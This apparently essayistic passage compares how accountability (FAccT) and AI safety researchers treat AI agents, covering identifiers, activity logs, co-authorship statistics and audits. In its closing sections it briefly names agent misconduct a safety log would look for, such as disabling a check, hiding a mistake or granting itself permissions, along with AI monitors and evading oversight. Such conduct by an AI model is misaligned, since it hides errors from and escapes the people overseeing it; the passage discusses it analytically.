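Some people in the accountability community think agents already get too much attention. *The AI Ethics Brief #193*, from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, said in June 2026 that the agentic future was "being marketed faster than it is arriving". In its poll of readers on where they felt the most immediate pressure, agents and accountability came last with three of the 28 votes (11%), while governance and surveillance tied for first with 29% each. The newsletter also said the share for agents and accountability would probably rise.

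The complaint about marketing was partly fair, because agents accounted for very little web traffic at the end of 2025. It does not fit software development well, because one coding agent alone had hundreds of thousands of users by the spring of 2026.

A more serious objection is that talk of future systems diverts attention from the people existing systems already harm. The organisers of a 2026 FAccT session called the AI Solidarity Lexicon applied this objection to vocabulary, arguing that terms such as "existential risk", "foundational models" and "hallucinations" had been "strategically cultivated and mainstreamed by EA-aligned AI safety communities" (EA stands for effective altruism). In their view, this language hides surveillance, discrimination, exploited labour and environmental costs from policymakers.

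They are right that a word can influence which harms people look for, but their account of where the words came from is less convincing. Researchers at Stanford coined the term "foundation models" in 2021, and researchers in natural language processing and computer vision used "hallucination" well before it became a common complaint about chatbots. "Agent" has an even longer history in economics and computer science.

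FAccT's programmes up to 2025 contain little evidence that agents have crowded out other subjects at the conference. In 2025, three of its 217 papers were about agents. Agents could still have displaced other subjects in government or in research funding, which a count of papers does not measure.

Labour came up in another session, on AI futures without artificial general intelligence. One organiser, Tina Park, pointed to workers already under AI-driven management who organise for better conditions, and asked what others could learn from them. Workers whose shifts are assigned by an agent might ask whether they ever agreed to that, as well as who answers for a bad decision. Chan and colleagues accept part of the criticism, acknowledging that even the apparent agency of software depends heavily on human labour, some of it exploited.

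Privacy critics object to the access that agents need. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, has warned that an agent that books tickets and tells the user's friends about it needs access to the user's browser, payment card, calendar and messages. Narrow, temporary permissions of the kind South and colleagues propose would reduce the privacy risk, but not by much if the agent is useful only when it can read everything.

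Disclosure can also hurt the people who use agents. Jessica He, Finola Finn and the other organisers of a session on the cost of honesty warned that people who reveal their use of AI may face stigma, especially if they belong to minority groups. Suppose a disabled tenant uses an agent to write to landlords, and every message carries the label "sent by an AI agent". Some landlords may take the tenant less seriously or not reply. An identifier that landlords can check only after a dispute would avoid this, but they would not know when they read a message that an agent wrote it. Proposals for identifiers have focused much more on surveillance than on this kind of harm.

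### What safety researchers took up

OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* in December 2023, six months after the FAccT paper. Yonadav Shavit and colleagues recommended seven practices, including letting users see what an agent is doing and having a second AI system monitor it automatically. They also suggested giving each running agent a unique identifier traceable to its user. Identification would stay optional in many settings to limit surveillance, but a bank or another tool provider could require it when the stakes were high.

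These measures are close to those in *Visibility into AI Agents*, which first appeared online a month later, so the tools did not simply pass from accountability research to a safety-minded laboratory. The two groups were reading each other's work before either had settled on a list of tools. The 2023 FAccT paper had already cited Shavit's work on tracking computing power and a report led by Miles Brundage, who also co-wrote OpenAI's paper.

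The tools then became a standard category in safety work. *AI Agent Governance: A Field Guide* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sorts ways to manage agents into five groups: alignment, control, visibility, security and integration into society. The visibility group includes agent identifiers and activity logs.

Proposals to limit the companies that build agents were taken up less. Chan and colleagues had suggested banning highly agentic systems in some sectors. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is a recommendation to test whether an agent is suitable for a task, which leaves the decision to the companies and users involved. Its paper discusses lost jobs and unequal adoption as indirect effects of agents, but none of its seven practices would reduce the power of a developer such as OpenAI, which is unsurprising in a company's own proposals.

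The International AI Safety Report is a more mixed case. The first full edition, in January 2025, had sections on bias, privacy, labour markets and market concentration as well as loss of control. Deborah Raji, known for her work on audits, helped write it, as did Stephen Casper and Tobin South, who have both worked on tracing or documenting agents. The 2026 edition concentrated on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It kept labour markets and human autonomy but no longer had separate sections on bias or market concentration. A narrower scope makes a report easier to keep up to date, but a minister who reads only this report will learn more about agents that evade oversight than about agents that wrongly reject applicants.

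### How often the two communities write together

The largest study of the divide is Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, including FAccT and AIES, and narrowed these to 6,442 using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, followed by a check with a language model. They classed papers with keywords from only one list as pure safety or pure ethics, and the 609 papers (9.5%) with keywords from both as mixed. They labelled authors in the same way, based on their papers.

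Roytburg and Miller then examined co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. The figure was 73.5% for safety authors alone and 68.2% for ethics authors alone.

The overall figure can be higher than both of its parts because collaborations between the two groups count in each group's total but only once in the overall total. If there were 735 collaborations between safety authors, 568 between ethics authors and 265 between the two groups, safety authors would have 735 of their 1,000 collaborations with one another (73.5%), and ethics authors 568 of their 833 (68.2%). Overall, 1,303 of the 1,568 collaborations would be within one group (83.1%).

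All three published figures fit this example, which has no mixed authors, but mixed authors made up 51.0% of the people in the network. The 83.1% therefore seems to leave out this majority and describe only collaborations between people who had stayed entirely on one side. Among the people it covers, the separation is still strong, because only about half of collaborations would stay on one side if people chose partners without regard to community.

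Other results are weaker than they appear in the study's summary. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two communities. Roytburg and Miller interpret this as a fragile link that depends on a few people. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from a few people writing many papers, whatever their subject.

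They also measured how many pairs of authors a chain of at most five collaborations connects:

| Pair of authors | Connected within five steps |
|---|---|
| Two safety authors | 23.6% |
| Two ethics authors | 15.0% |
| One of each | 16.9% |

The last figure is below the 21.5% that random labels would give, so there is some separation between the two groups. But by this measure an ethics author is slightly closer to a typical safety author than to another ethics author. This may be partly because ethics researchers come from many disciplines.

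The labels are a particular problem for research on agents. "Agentic AI" and "loss of control" are on the safety list, while "algorithmic accountability" and "meaningful human control" are on the ethics list. A fairness researcher who wrote about agentic AI and used none of the ethics terms would count as a pure safety author. The study therefore cannot show which community took up research on agents, or whether that research brought the two together.

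The divide also involves more than two communities. Cranefield and Oren complain that computer scientists who build systems of many agents have engaged little with what other fields know about accountability. That may be changing. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) cites Bovens's definition of accountability and Chappidi and colleagues' criticism of record-keeping, together with a test of how well agents resist hidden instructions. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) cites the same test and the AIES paper on networks of agents.

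### What a citation can hide

Roytburg and Miller chose not to count citations, partly because they consider citations an imperfect sign of how people received an idea. For example, Chan and colleagues cite AI Myths and work by Johnson and Verdicchio in their 2023 paper to disagree with them, but in a citation count both references would be counted as support.

The same uncertainty applies to papers that cite Chan and colleagues. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of how software developers supervise coding agents, cites the 2023 paper, but the citation alone does not show whether that paper influenced the study's design. Citation counts also miss people who picked up an idea from a colleague or a talk and never cited its source, and they overstate the influence of authors who cite themselves.

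### One log, two purposes

According to Roytburg and Miller, safety research treats alignment as a problem of control, and ethics research treats it as a problem of justice. Both approaches can lead researchers to request the same activity log, for example a company's record of what its hiring agent did. A safety researcher would want to know whether the agent had disabled a check, hidden a mistake or given itself new permissions. An accountability researcher would want to know whether it had rejected qualified applicants from one group, and whether those applicants could find out and object.

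The two researchers would design the log differently. The safety researcher might want it to record every command and all the model's written reasoning, and might prefer that neither the agent nor outsiders know exactly what the monitor looks for. The accountability researcher would need a way for a rejected applicant's lawyer to obtain the relevant entries, as well as information about applicants' race or sex, which the safety researcher has little use for. If the company has a limited budget, or privacy law limits what it may store, the log will leave out some of what one of them wants.

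Safety and accountability researchers would also disagree about what counts as success, since an agent that perfectly obeys an unfair employer would satisfy many safety researchers but not accountability researchers.

The two communities therefore have mostly different purposes for the tools they both propose. They agree that a developer's assurances are not enough and that somebody needs evidence of what the agent did. They agree much less about who should receive that evidence and what power the recipient should have.

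Roytburg and Miller suggest that the communities build shared tests, such as one that requires a model to resist manipulation and treat groups fairly at the same time. An audit of the hiring agent could do this with little extra work by testing for bias and cheating in the same runs, and an agent that passed only one test would fail the audit.
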